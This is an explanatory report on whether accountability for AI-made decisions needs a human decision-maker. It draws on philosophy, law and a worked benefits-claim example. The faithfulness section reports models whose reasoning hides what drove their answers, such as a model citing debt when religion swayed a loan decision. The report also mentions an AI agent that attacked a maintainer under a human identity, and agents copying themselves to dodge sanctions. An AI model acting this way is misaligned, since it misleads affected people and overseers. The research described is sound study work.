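# Does accountability for consequential decisions require a human decision-maker?

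## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for a decision?

Banks, courts, hospitals and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about individual people or to advise the staff who make them. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) lists mortgages, criminal sentences, release from prison and medical treatment among the uses. Some of these decisions are wrong, and a person who has lost an income or a year of liberty may want to know who is accountable for the mistake. When people made the whole decision, the answer was usually a particular person or office. The answer is less obvious when software makes part of the decision, and philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether anybody can be accountable for a decision that no human made.

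In an invented example, a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Its caseworkers get 8% of claims wrong and its AI system gets 3% wrong, so there would be 8,000 wrong decisions a year if caseworkers decided every claim and 3,000 if the AI system did. One of the wrong decisions refuses money to a claimant who qualifies, because the calculation treated a single gift from a relative as regular income. Who is accountable for that refusal depends partly on what accountability means.

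### An actor, a forum and an account

The usual definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union. He describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". Johnson treats this as a careful statement of a consensus view. Researchers on AI still start from it, and *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) is one example.

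The actor may be one official or a whole organisation. The forum is the person or body the actor must answer to, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or sometimes a journalist. The process has stages. In the claimant's case, the agency would first tell an appeal tribunal what it decided and on what grounds. The tribunal would then ask why a gift counted as income. Finally, it would find the refusal wrong and order the agency to pay.

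Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences, the last part of the definition, belong in it. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes giving an account from volunteering information. Only the possibility is required, so a forum that accepts the explanation need not impose anything. Bovens also prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people without any formal power to punish. Consequences range from fines and dismissal to the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras.

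This narrow definition excludes several things that are also called accountability. If the agency published its system's source code but nobody could question it about a refusal, it would be transparent but not accountable. A ministry that steers the agency through budgets and instructions controls it, but that kind of control involves no explanation. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which people praise in a conscientious official, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can call that official to account. The definition here covers only the mechanism, so a fair-minded caseworker whose refusals no one can challenge has the virtue but is not accountable in this sense.

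Johnson amends one part of Bovens's account, the requirement that the actor feel obliged to come forward. Under that requirement, a president who denies owing anyone an explanation would fall outside accountability altogether, when it is more natural to say that the president is defying it. Johnson therefore treats accountability as a social practice that can be more or less developed, and argues that repeated demands for an explanation can help create the obligation to give one. This matters for AI because accountability practices there are young. When a bridge collapses, investigators can compare the work of designers, beam manufacturers and installers with established standards. In 2022 Johnson found few comparable norms for how organisations should design or use algorithms.

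Large organisations raise a further difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a policy or decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. To deal with this, a forum can call to account the organisation itself, its most senior official on behalf of everyone below, any member on behalf of the whole, or each individual for their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last option is the most morally adequate because it fits the sanction to each person's conduct. He thinks it is rarely fair to call any one member to account for everything. Calling the organisation to account is practical because the forum need not first establish which official met the conditions for blame.

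Under this definition, the actor who gives the account need not be the individual who made the decision. Ministers, for example, answer to parliaments for decisions made by caseworkers they have never met. But that actor must be able to explain and justify what happened, and the argument over AI begins with this requirement.

### Causing, blame and liability

Something can cause a harm without being accountable for it. A cracked beam may cause a bridge to fall, but a beam can't give reasons, so investigators use the crack to find the people whose work they should question. Conversely, the head of the benefits agency may owe an account of the refusal even if they never handled the file.

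Moral responsibility, by contrast, concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise. Philosophers commonly attach two conditions to it. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains the epistemic condition for the outcomes of actions: the person must have been aware of the likely consequences, or at least could and should have been. When a harm seems to call for someone to blame and no one meets the conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. An actor can still owe an account in such a case, and the account may be what establishes that nobody was at fault. A person can also be to blame without ever answering to a forum, as when someone betrays a friend and is never found out.

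Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to pay for a harm or undergo a punishment. Courts are one of several kinds of forum that can hold someone accountable, and a person or company can be liable while giving very little explanation of their decisions. Under strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, a company may simply pay.

The philosopher David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes three conceptions of moral responsibility. Conduct is attributable to people when it reflects their character, as when we call someone cruel or generous. People are answerable when others can assess the reasons they took to justify what they did. They are accountable, in Shoemaker's sense, when they are liable to sanction for flouting the basic demands of a relationship, and an angry reproach counts as a sanction. A husband who buys his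 wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary is answerable for it, while one who has several affairs is accountable. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same title, objects that both husbands are simply answerable and that the second has done something worse. Smith points out that if the wife lost her temper over the flowers, it would change nothing about the husband or his conduct.

This report does not need to settle the dispute, because on either view a demand for reasons can be legitimate whether or not a sanction should follow. A caseworker can owe a claimant an explanation and turn out to have done nothing wrong. Shoemaker uses "accountability" to mean liability to sanction, while Bovens uses it for the whole exchange, from the explanation to the judgement and its consequences. People who ask who is accountable for an AI system's decision are using the word in Bovens's sense. Accountability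 in this sense includes answerability, which means being open to the demand for reasons.

### What accountability is for

Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, advise first settling why the agency should give an account, because the purpose affects who should answer, to whom and by what standard. The claimant's most immediate interest is redress, meaning the money and any compensation due for the delay. Accountability can also improve future conduct through deterrence and learning. An agency or official that expects consequences has a motive to take care, and if the account reveals that the agency has been treating gifts as income, the agency can correct the fault for every later claimant. Bovens adds two more purposes. One is democratic control, since voters and their representatives cannot judge how an agency uses its powers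 unless it reports to them. The other is preventing abuse by officials whom no one else can check.

Another reason, which administrative lawyers call dignitarian, is that people affected by a decision deserve a hearing and reasons as a matter of respect, whether or not these change the outcome. Williams and colleagues quote the American constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe's view that "to be a person, rather than a thing, is at least to be consulted".

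These ends can conflict. Bovens observes that courts that strike down laws restrain the abuse of power but also limit what an elected legislature can do, and that overly strict democratic control can turn agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies". At the invented agency, a scheme that automatically repaid every claimant whose refusal proved wrong would provide redress quickly but give nobody a hearing. Threatening caseworkers with dismissal might make them careful, but it might also make them hide mistakes the agency could learn from.

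The purposes of accountability also differ in who has to take part. Any organization with money can provide redress. Learning from an error requires people who understand how it arose, and they may be engineers who have never seen a claim. Respecting the claimant may require a person who listens, though this is disputed. Accountability may therefore require a human decision-maker for some purposes but not others. Williams and colleagues decline to rank the purposes and leave the choice to moral, political and economic argument.

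### Three ways of dividing the decision

The agency could combine its caseworkers and its AI system in three ways. In the first, a caseworker reads the claim, sees the system's estimate and decides. In the second, the system produces a decision and an overseer, whose job is to review its outputs, approves or overrides it. In the third, the system decides and the letter goes out without anyone having looked at the case, although people chose the system, tested it and set its thresholds.

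*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorts AI incidents on a similar scale taken from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Two of its rules help with borderline cases. An organisation counts as having a human "in the loop" only if a person reviews each case, so a threshold that applies automatically to every claim does not qualify. The person harmed by the decision never counts as that human, so a claimant who spots the error in a refusal letter does not count as the agency's human reviewer.

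The second arrangement has two versions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human who acts as a gate from one who acts as a switch. A gate must sign each refusal before it takes effect, even if signing is routine, while a switch can step in to stop refusals that would otherwise go out. Someone who reads through last month's refusals is neither, because that review can change how the system treats later claims but comes too late to stop the decisions already made.

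Requiring a human to approve each decision can also provide very little scrutiny. One overseer reviewing 100,000 claims over 250 eight-hour working days would have to review 400 a day, with little more than a minute for each.

Outsiders also can't always tell whether a person is taking a system's advice or approving its decision. An agency may describe its caseworkers as decision-makers when in practice they ratify what the system has decided. In both the first arrangement and the gated version of the second, nothing happens without a person, but the two differ in where the judgement forms. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* distinguishes people who reach their own view alongside a machine from people whose view comes partly from the machine's. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that an operator can keep formal responsibility while the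 system shifts the operator's attention and confidence.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, reduces the standard definition of accountability to a forum's ability to obtain information from the actor, discuss it with the actor, and impose a sanction.

Under the first arrangement, all three are possible. The caseworker can say, "I saw the payment on the bank statement and took it for wages." A supervisor or tribunal can question that explanation, the agency can discipline the caseworker for carelessness, and the tribunal can order the agency to pay. However, the stated reason may not be the real one, since the caseworker may have copied the system's figure.

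Under the second, the overseer can explain the approval, but perhaps only by saying that nothing looked unusual. It may be that only the agency's technical staff or the developer, the organisation that built the system, can explain why it counted the gift as income. An overseer acting as a switch may never have opened the file, and could describe only how they monitored the system. The overseer can still be sanctioned, since their name is on the process. It is less clear that they should be when they come from a workforce that errs in 8% of cases and are expected to catch the mistakes of a system that errs in 3%.

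Under the third, no official weighed the claim, so none can describe doing so. The agency can still be the accountable party. It can retrieve the data, work out how the gift entered the calculation, and defend its choice of the system on the grounds that it makes 5,000 fewer wrong decisions a year than caseworkers would. A tribunal can reject that defence and order payment, and the head of the agency can lose their job. But the lower average error rate justifies the policy of using the system, not the particular refusal the claimant asked about.

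The agency may also point to the developer, and the developer to the agency. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "accountability sink" for a structure, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, that absorbs blame so that nobody can tell who should answer for a decision. They also argue that in some set-ups no available actor can fill that role, however hard anyone tries, unless the set-up changes. In one of their cases, an AI agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its contribution. The agent operated under a human identity, and its operator could not be identified. The benefits agency, by contrast, is known to the claimant and can be summoned by a court. But under the third arrangement, it cannot give the claimant a person who considered the claim and can say why it failed.

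## Why do some argue that accountability needs a human decision-maker?

A short version of the argument appears on a typed page that reportedly comes from a 1979 IBM training presentation. It begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision." *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, attributes the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and gives no further source.

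The page is probably a real IBM handout, although nobody has produced the original and only one person's word supports its date. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects what is known about it. A Twitter user probably posted the first photograph in February 2017, and later wrote that a flood had destroyed the page in 2019. An IBM archivist searched several times and found no copy, but this is weak evidence against the page because branch offices apparently produced a lot of material that never reached the archive. The photograph is stronger evidence that the page is real, because other text shows through the paper, and a forger would have had to invent that text even though hardly anyone would read it. *IBM*, a thread on the discussion forum Metabunk, reproduces a transcription, which lists a computer's accountability as "none whatsoever" under the heading "The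 computer mandate".

One contributor to the thread rejects the IBM argument, arguing that whoever delegated authority to the computer "is certainly accountable". Anyone who defends the IBM argument needs to answer this objection.

### The argument in full

The philosopher Trystan Goetze, in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, fills in the reasoning with the example of a loan. An applicant whom a human adviser turns down can ask for the adviser's reasons, dispute them, and complain to a supervisor or regulator, who may punish the adviser. An applicant whom a computer turns down may be unable to do any of this. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

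1. When a decision seriously affects someone, there must be somebody who can explain it, answer challenges to it and face a sanction for it.
2. That somebody must be whoever made the decision.
3. A human being can do these things, and an AI system cannot do them in the way accountability requires.

Therefore, a human being must make every decision that seriously affects someone.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and none of them is about accuracy. If the argument is sound, the benefits agency must not send out refusals that no official has considered, even though its AI system makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers. The IBM page leaves out the second premise. Most defenders of human decision-makers concentrate on the third and give three separate reasons for it.

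### Reporting the reasons that produced the decision

A caseworker who refuses a claim normally has reasons and can state them. The first argument for requiring a human decision-maker is that an AI system has no such reasons to report, even if its output comes with a fluent justification.

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, applies this to unemployment benefits in Nevada. The state planned to have a Google system read hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the recommendation, which was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale, a law professor, worries that a hurried referee would miss factual errors. Pasquale also objects that a system trained on past rulings can write a plausible justification for a new one, so a claimant could receive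 a reasoned decision even though nobody had reasoned about the claim. In Pasquale's view, a legal opinion should reflect "authentic intellectual and emotional engagement with a case". Pasquale allows exceptions where the facts are simple or the stakes are low, such as a ticket for a driver caught on camera running a red light or an online fishing licence application, provided the person can appeal to a human.

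Pasquale supports the point about AI by calling it "merely a next-token predictor", a program that repeatedly estimates which piece of text should come next. That describes how the system produces words, but it does not settle whether the reasons the system gives affected its recommendation. If the agency's system would have approved the claim without counting the gift as income, then the gift explains the refusal, and an engineer could discover this by changing the input and rerunning the system. The system still differs from a caseworker if, as Pasquale believes, it does not understand what a refusal would mean for the claimant.

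Huq (2020), also a law professor, doubts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that human decision-makers have the advantage here. Huq points out that human minds are opaque too, and that officials make many serious decisions without giving reasons. Police officers usually don't explain why they stop people in the street, and the US Supreme Court usually doesn't explain why it declines to hear appeals. These examples show that having a human decide does not guarantee an account. They are weaker evidence against the first ground, which concerns what a human could provide if a forum insisted, because a police officer who explained nothing in the street can still testify about the stop in court.

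### Facing the person affected

The claimant may also want to put their case to someone and get a response. Kun observes that people often cannot question today's AI systems or discuss a decision with them, and Goetze argues that a computer can consider only the kinds of information it was built to accept. This describes a credit-scoring program well but a chatbot less well, since a claimant can type any argument into a chatbot and get a reply. If only a human can properly answer the claimant, it must be for some reason other than the ability to hold a conversation.

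In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Susienka argues that when a court sentences a defendant to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to cover a treatment that would save a patient's life, respect for the person affected requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. Whoever bears it must understand what the decision means for that particular person's life, endorse it as their own judgement, and communicate it; passing on a system's output does not count. Susienka takes this idea of respect from Stephen Darwall, who calls it recognition respect. People deserve it because they are human moral agents, whatever their merits. Susienka accepts that AI systems may be agents in a rudimentary sense, because they pursue goals and react to their surroundings, but denies that they can take responsibility for a judgement or share the vulnerability that makes compassion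 possible.

Susienka supposes that the system is accurate and unbiased and that human experts would agree with every decision. The loss Susienka describes therefore occurs even when the sentence is right, unlike a responsibility gap. This loss is most serious where someone already has duties to the person concerned, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. Susienka also fears harm to the decision-makers. Judges who have to impose a punishment themselves keep facing the question of whether the law that prescribes it is just, and people who hand over such judgements may lose the habit of asking it.

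Huq disputes the assumption that a human decision shows more respect. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, the official may judge a person in minutes, may take a dislike to them, and will learn things about them that they would rather keep private. Huq thinks an impersonal machine could sometimes do less harm to a person's dignity. Some commercial evidence suggests that people don't always want a human to decide. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), which discusses Huq's article, Cary Coglianese notes that eBay offers buyers and sellers a fully automated tool for settling disputes, and that customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. But the stakes in these disputes are much lower than in criminal sentencing, and customer satisfaction doesn't disprove a claim about what respect requires.

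Susienka's claim is also narrower than the conclusion of the argument above. It concerns only high-stakes decisions, and Susienka would let the public decide which ones qualify. People who have suffered biased treatment from human officials might reasonably choose an AI judge, and Susienka does not want to stop them. Susienka also accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall despite the loss. This concession matters a great deal if requiring a human decision would cause thousands of eligible people to lose income that they would have kept under the more accurate system.

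### Suffering a sanction

The third reason is that a sanction works only on someone who has something to lose. A caseworker can lose a job, and the dismissal may show the claimant that the agency took the wrong seriously. Nguyen and colleagues call accountability "conceptually incomplete" when its target is an AI agent that cannot understand or experience consequences. Some writers think developers could build systems that respond to correction or punishment. The best-known argument that assumes they cannot build such systems comes from Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher.

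In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The system does this deliberately, not through a malfunction, and has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an AI system is in control, and rules out the candidates one at a time.

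Sparrow first considers blaming the programmers. He thinks this would be fair only if they had been negligent, and they might not have been. They may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. And a system that learns from experience will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow says that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. This argument assumes that programmers who knowingly build a machine that can make unforeseeable choices are excused because they couldn't foresee a particular one.

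The second is the commanding officer who sent the aircraft out. An officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for shells that land off target, because the officer accepted that risk in giving the order. Sparrow agrees that the same would hold for an autonomous weapon if its autonomy meant only that it was hard to predict. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow argues, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, so blaming the officer becomes unfair. This argument depends on what "really chooses" means, and Sparrow admits that the idea "must remain somewhat mysterious". Sparrow also assumes that the officer needed control over the choice of target, not just over the decision to launch. Philosophers who deny that there is a responsibility gap usually attack this assumption.

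The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone morally responsible means treating them as a proper object of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. He thinks punishment requires the kind of suffering that could move others to sympathy, or to remorse if the machine later proved innocent. He doesn't expect any machine to suffer this way in the foreseeable future. If one did, it would be a moral person, and an army that sent it to war would still be risking the death of one of its own soldiers. Anyone who thinks responsibility doesn't require the possibility of punishment, or that punishment doesn't require suffering, has no reason to accept this argument.

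Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. The argument also needs the premise that a just war requires somebody whom we can justly hold responsible for each death. Sparrow calls this the minimum respect due to an enemy, and adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow accepts wartime accidents for which nobody is to blame as regrettable exceptions, but objects to a weapon that makes blame impossible as a rule. An army could try to restore accountability by blaming the officer anyway, but that would be unjust to the officer.

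Sparrow's argument by elimination works only if the list of candidates is complete, and it omits the army and the state. Neither can suffer as a person does, but both can explain their actions to a court or a parliament and pay compensation. Sparrow also requires an individual who deserves punishment, which is more than accountability requires in the sense used here. The argument relies on principles specific to the law and ethics of war, so it does not automatically apply to a benefits agency.

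### The retribution gap

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, applies the problem to everyday uses of robots, such as self-driving cars. Danaher separates two things that victims may want. One is compensation, which the law can provide without finding anyone at fault, through strict liability, rules that make one party pay for another's acts, or an insurance fund. The other is retribution, which means punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it, in proportion to their guilt. Psychological experiments suggest that most people want retribution when someone has been harmed, even if they say they favour punishment only as a deterrent.

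As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for somebody to punish. Robots lack the mental capacities that guilt requires. Their makers will often not have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent, and when a large team built the robot, each member's share of any blame will be small. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. Fining the company may not satisfy them. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people demanded that individual bankers suffer for it, and fining the banks did not satisfy that demand.

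Companies could close the gap by agreeing in advance that their senior managers will answer for whatever their robots do, as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher is wary of this because managers could suffer injustices like the one done to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The United States executed him in 1946 for his soldiers' war crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. But if the gap stays open, the public may blame scapegoats or lose respect for a legal system that punishes no one.

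Danaher says explicitly that none of this is an objection to using robots. A strict believer in retribution need not see a problem, since no guilty person is escaping punishment. The gap arises because people want retribution, and it would take a further argument to show that they are entitled to it. Putting a human in charge would also only partly close the gap, because on Danaher's own standard ordinary carelessness is not bad enough to deserve retribution. A caseworker who misread a bank statement and mistook a gift for wages would not deserve it, so the claimant who wanted someone to suffer would be just as disappointed as if a machine had made the error.

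### Must the person who answers be the one who decided?

Suppose that all three grounds are correct, and that only a human can explain a decision, face the people it affects and suffer for getting it wrong. Then a human must answer for the agency's refusal. But concluding that a human must also have made that decision requires the argument's second premise, that whoever answers for a decision must be the one who made it.

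That premise is false as a general rule. Ministers already answer for their caseworkers' decisions, and Goetze adds the example of parents, who cannot control or foresee everything their children do. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, people still expect the parents to apologise, explain, and put things right, without blaming them as if they had thrown the stone. Goetze thinks the people who build and deploy AI systems should take responsibility for them in the same way. Governments that endorse a right to a human decision also do not always require a human to decide first. One version described in *The right to human decision* (2026) lets a person appeal an AI system's decision to a human reviewer.

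A defender could reply that the premise holds for the kind of accountability that matters here, and could cite the three grounds in support. The need for a sanction gives little support, since a forum can sanction the agency or its head. The defender might argue, following Sparrow, that nobody deserves a sanction for a decision they did not control. But the agency's head did control the decisions to buy the system, test it and let it run, and can be sanctioned for those.

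Even if someone must face the claimant, that person need not be the original decision-maker. On appeal, claimants routinely put their case to officials who had no part in the refusal, and an official who can reverse it may be more useful to them than the caseworker who issued it. Susienka's version is different because the respect must be part of making the decision and can't be supplied afterwards. If Susienka is right, some decisions do need a human decision-maker, but not for the sake of accountability. A judge who agonised over a sentence but answered to nobody for it would have borne its moral weight without being accountable.

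The first ground can supply the missing premise. If an account must contain the reasons that actually moved the decision-maker, and must come from the person they moved, then nobody else can give it. The head of the agency or an engineer could only reconstruct what happened. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case that Pasquale discusses, a court imposed a similar requirement. A minister had to consider submissions from Aboriginal women about land that they held sacred and a developer wanted to build on. The judges held that relying on a summary was not enough, because the minister had to "apply his own mind" to the submissions and could not adopt someone else's assessment of them. Pasquale wants courts to use doctrines like this against officials who lean too heavily on AI. But the statute gave the decision to the minister personally, so the ruling does not show that every decision needs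 the same treatment.

It is harder to show that claimants are generally entitled to the reasons the decision-maker acted on. The claimant in the invented case needs to know that the agency counted the gift as income, and needs a chance to argue that it should not have. Anyone who understands the calculation and the rules can explain this and either defend it or concede the point. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) even allows a person to be answerable by justifying the instructions that govern a system.

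The decision-maker's actual reasons matter most when a forum suspects a bad motive. A caseworker who dislikes a claimant can refuse the claim and hide that motive by citing a valid rule that justifies the refusal, so the forum has to find out the real reason. Human decision-makers can help solve this problem, but they also create it, since the caseworker has a strong incentive to lie. Pasquale concedes that it may also be very hard to tell afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments or left that work to a machine.

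## Could an AI system itself be held to account?

The case for a human decision-maker assumes that an AI system cannot explain a decision, answer challenges to it or face a sanction in the way accountability requires. The blogger Andy Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, disagrees with the IBM page and thinks computers are easier to hold accountable than people. Companies routinely record everything a program does, alter it when it gives bad advice and replace every copy overnight with an improved version, none of which employers can do with their staff. Masley thinks people who call computers unaccountable mean that nobody can punish a computer socially. He accepts this but regards social punishment as a clumsy way to improve behaviour, because many people behave badly despite it, whereas engineers can change a program directly.

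Masley's main example is a Waymo driverless taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. Masley estimates that human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. A human driver can speed away before anyone reads the number plate, but a Waymo car is easy to identify by its branding. Bad publicity costs the company money, so Waymo has a strong incentive to improve the software.

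This shows that a driverless car is easier to trace and correct than a human driver. But the company is the one that receives the complaint, loses the money and decides what to change. Its engineers control the car, which is not the same as holding it accountable in Bovens's sense. The cat's owner can't inspect the car's records unless the company or a court provides them. Masley therefore gives a good reason to think that a company can answer for its computers, but not that the computers can answer for themselves.

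### Correction and answering

Masley also assumes that punishment has no purpose beyond changing behaviour. Retributivists, who value retribution for its own sake, deny this. A reader commenting on Masley's essay argues against them that training an AI system already achieves everything accountability is for, and asks why revenge on something that isn't conscious would matter. Retributivists can agree that hurting a machine is pointless, because they think a machine can't deserve punishment and so can't be held to account. The remaining dispute is over how much victims lose when nobody deserves punishment, and whether fewer road deaths would make up for that loss. The commenter thinks they clearly would.

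Another objection, which does not depend on wanting anyone to suffer, is that Masley's argument covers one purpose of accountability, preventing the next error, but leaves out redress and respect for the person affected. Suppose that engineers retrain the benefits agency's system so that it stops counting gifts as income. Later claimants will benefit, but the claimant the system refused still has no money and no explanation, and may never hear about the change. If a caseworker had made the mistake and then taken a training course, the agency would still owe the claimant a corrected decision, and the caseworker might still owe an apology. A retrained model owes the claimant nothing, because it has no money to repay the claimant with and no ongoing relationship with them to repair.

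The agency can supply the redress, but whether the AI system could supply the explanation depends on how trustworthy its reports about its own decisions are.

### Can an AI system report its own reasons?

Another commenter on Masley's essay concedes that a driver's memory of an accident may be partly reconstructed, but thinks it still rests on thoughts the driver had. The commenter argues that an AI system would produce a plausible story with no connection to its computation. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI systems' accounts are connected to their computation, but not reliably.

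Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it states the factors that influenced the answer. Young (2026) tested this in *Lie to Me* by adding hints, such as a suggested answer, to 498 multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases in which a hint changed a model's choice. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on which of the 12 models was tested. Young reports that an earlier test by other researchers found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three methods of classifying the answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same cases.

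Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Someone who received only the final answer would usually not learn about it.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on decisions about people in hiring, loans and university admissions. They gave each model pairs of applications that differed in one respect, then checked whether the difference changed the decision and whether the model's reasoning cited it. In one pair of loan applications, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants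 from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion reversed a decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

If a rejected applicant had asked that model for its reasons, it would probably have cited debt. The researchers' test revealed the influence of religion without relying on the model's own account. A caseworker can't be tested this way, because nobody can make a person forget a file and decide it again with one sentence changed. To that extent Masley is right that computers are easier to investigate than people, but the explanation comes from the investigator rather than the computer.

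Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion by asking whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its other decisions. They gave 18 models tasks such as judging from a short profile whether a patient had heart disease. Other models, acting as observers, then predicted how each model would judge a slightly different patient, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

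(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations would have added 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence against the claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs.

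However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men again. A tribunal can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is misleading in this way.

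*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) also requires a model's report to arise from the same process as its decision, so that a report that is accurate by coincidence doesn't qualify. The researchers trained a model to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as caring a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. In a separate session, they asked the model how much weight each feature carried. Partway through training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. With further training these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. Choosing and reporting also shared more internal components in the versions that reported accurately. An investigator might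 therefore be able to check whether a report comes from the process that made the decision without trusting the report's content, but so far the method has worked only in this artificial setting.

These failures may not be permanent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that developers train models to produce fluent and knowledgeable text rather than accurate descriptions of themselves. Training aimed at self-description can make the reports more faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. The reasoning may therefore be more faithful for a long benefits calculation than for a quick impression of whether someone is creditworthy, though even necessary reasoning can leave out something that affected the result.

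*Follow the Norm* (2026) proposes treating the reasons an AI system gives in high-stakes settings as "accountable testimony", and cites Bovens in support. In its own experiments, however, a system that stated a moral rule was not reliably more likely to follow it when pursuing a goal. But courts already hear unreliable witnesses, and people invent reasons too, so a tribunal could treat the system's explanation as one piece of evidence. It could ask the agency to test that explanation by rerunning the claim without the gift, but the agency would still be the party giving the account.

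### Giving an AI system something to lose

Even with a perfectly accurate explanation of the decision, a claimant could not collect compensation from an AI system, because it owns nothing. Some lawyers and computer scientists propose making certain AI systems legal persons, as companies already are, so that they could own property.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. A legal system could let people sue an AI agent and seize its money without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. They worry most about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and then harms someone. Maritime law handles a similar problem, owners who are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, by letting a court arrest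 a ship and sell it to pay a claim. In the same way, a court could seize an agent's operating funds or order the "arrest" of its software.

For agents with a known owner, Leibo and colleagues borrow from Roman law. A Roman slaveholder could give an enslaved person a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and its value capped the slaveholder's liability. The modern version would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover damage it might do. A court could revoke that registration, and the agent could then no longer legally trade.

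Software can escape these sanctions more easily than a ship can. A sanctioned agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the people behind an indebted company sometimes abandon it and start another. Leibo and colleagues suggest identities that nobody can transfer, deposits that an agent forfeits for violations, and records of which agent created which. They also propose that the companies providing the underlying models refuse to serve unregistered agents. The scheme depends heavily on this refusal, because an owner who wants to stay hidden has little reason to register an agent voluntarily.

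### A company run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), two law professors and a philosopher, work out a more detailed scheme in *How to Count AIs*. They begin with the problem that it is hard to tell which AI did something when one agent can copy itself seventeen times, consult models from other companies and delete its helpers afterwards. They think holding humans liable is necessary but not enough. If a supermarket chain's employee went on a killing spree, a law that could punish only the chain would do little to deter the employee, the only one who knew about it beforehand. They argue that AI agents likewise make decisions that their owners can't foresee or monitor.

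Their answer is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It would work as follows:

1. The owners register the company. A public registry records its identification number, its human owners and the cryptographic keys that prove an action is the company's. A change of owner takes effect only when someone records it publicly.
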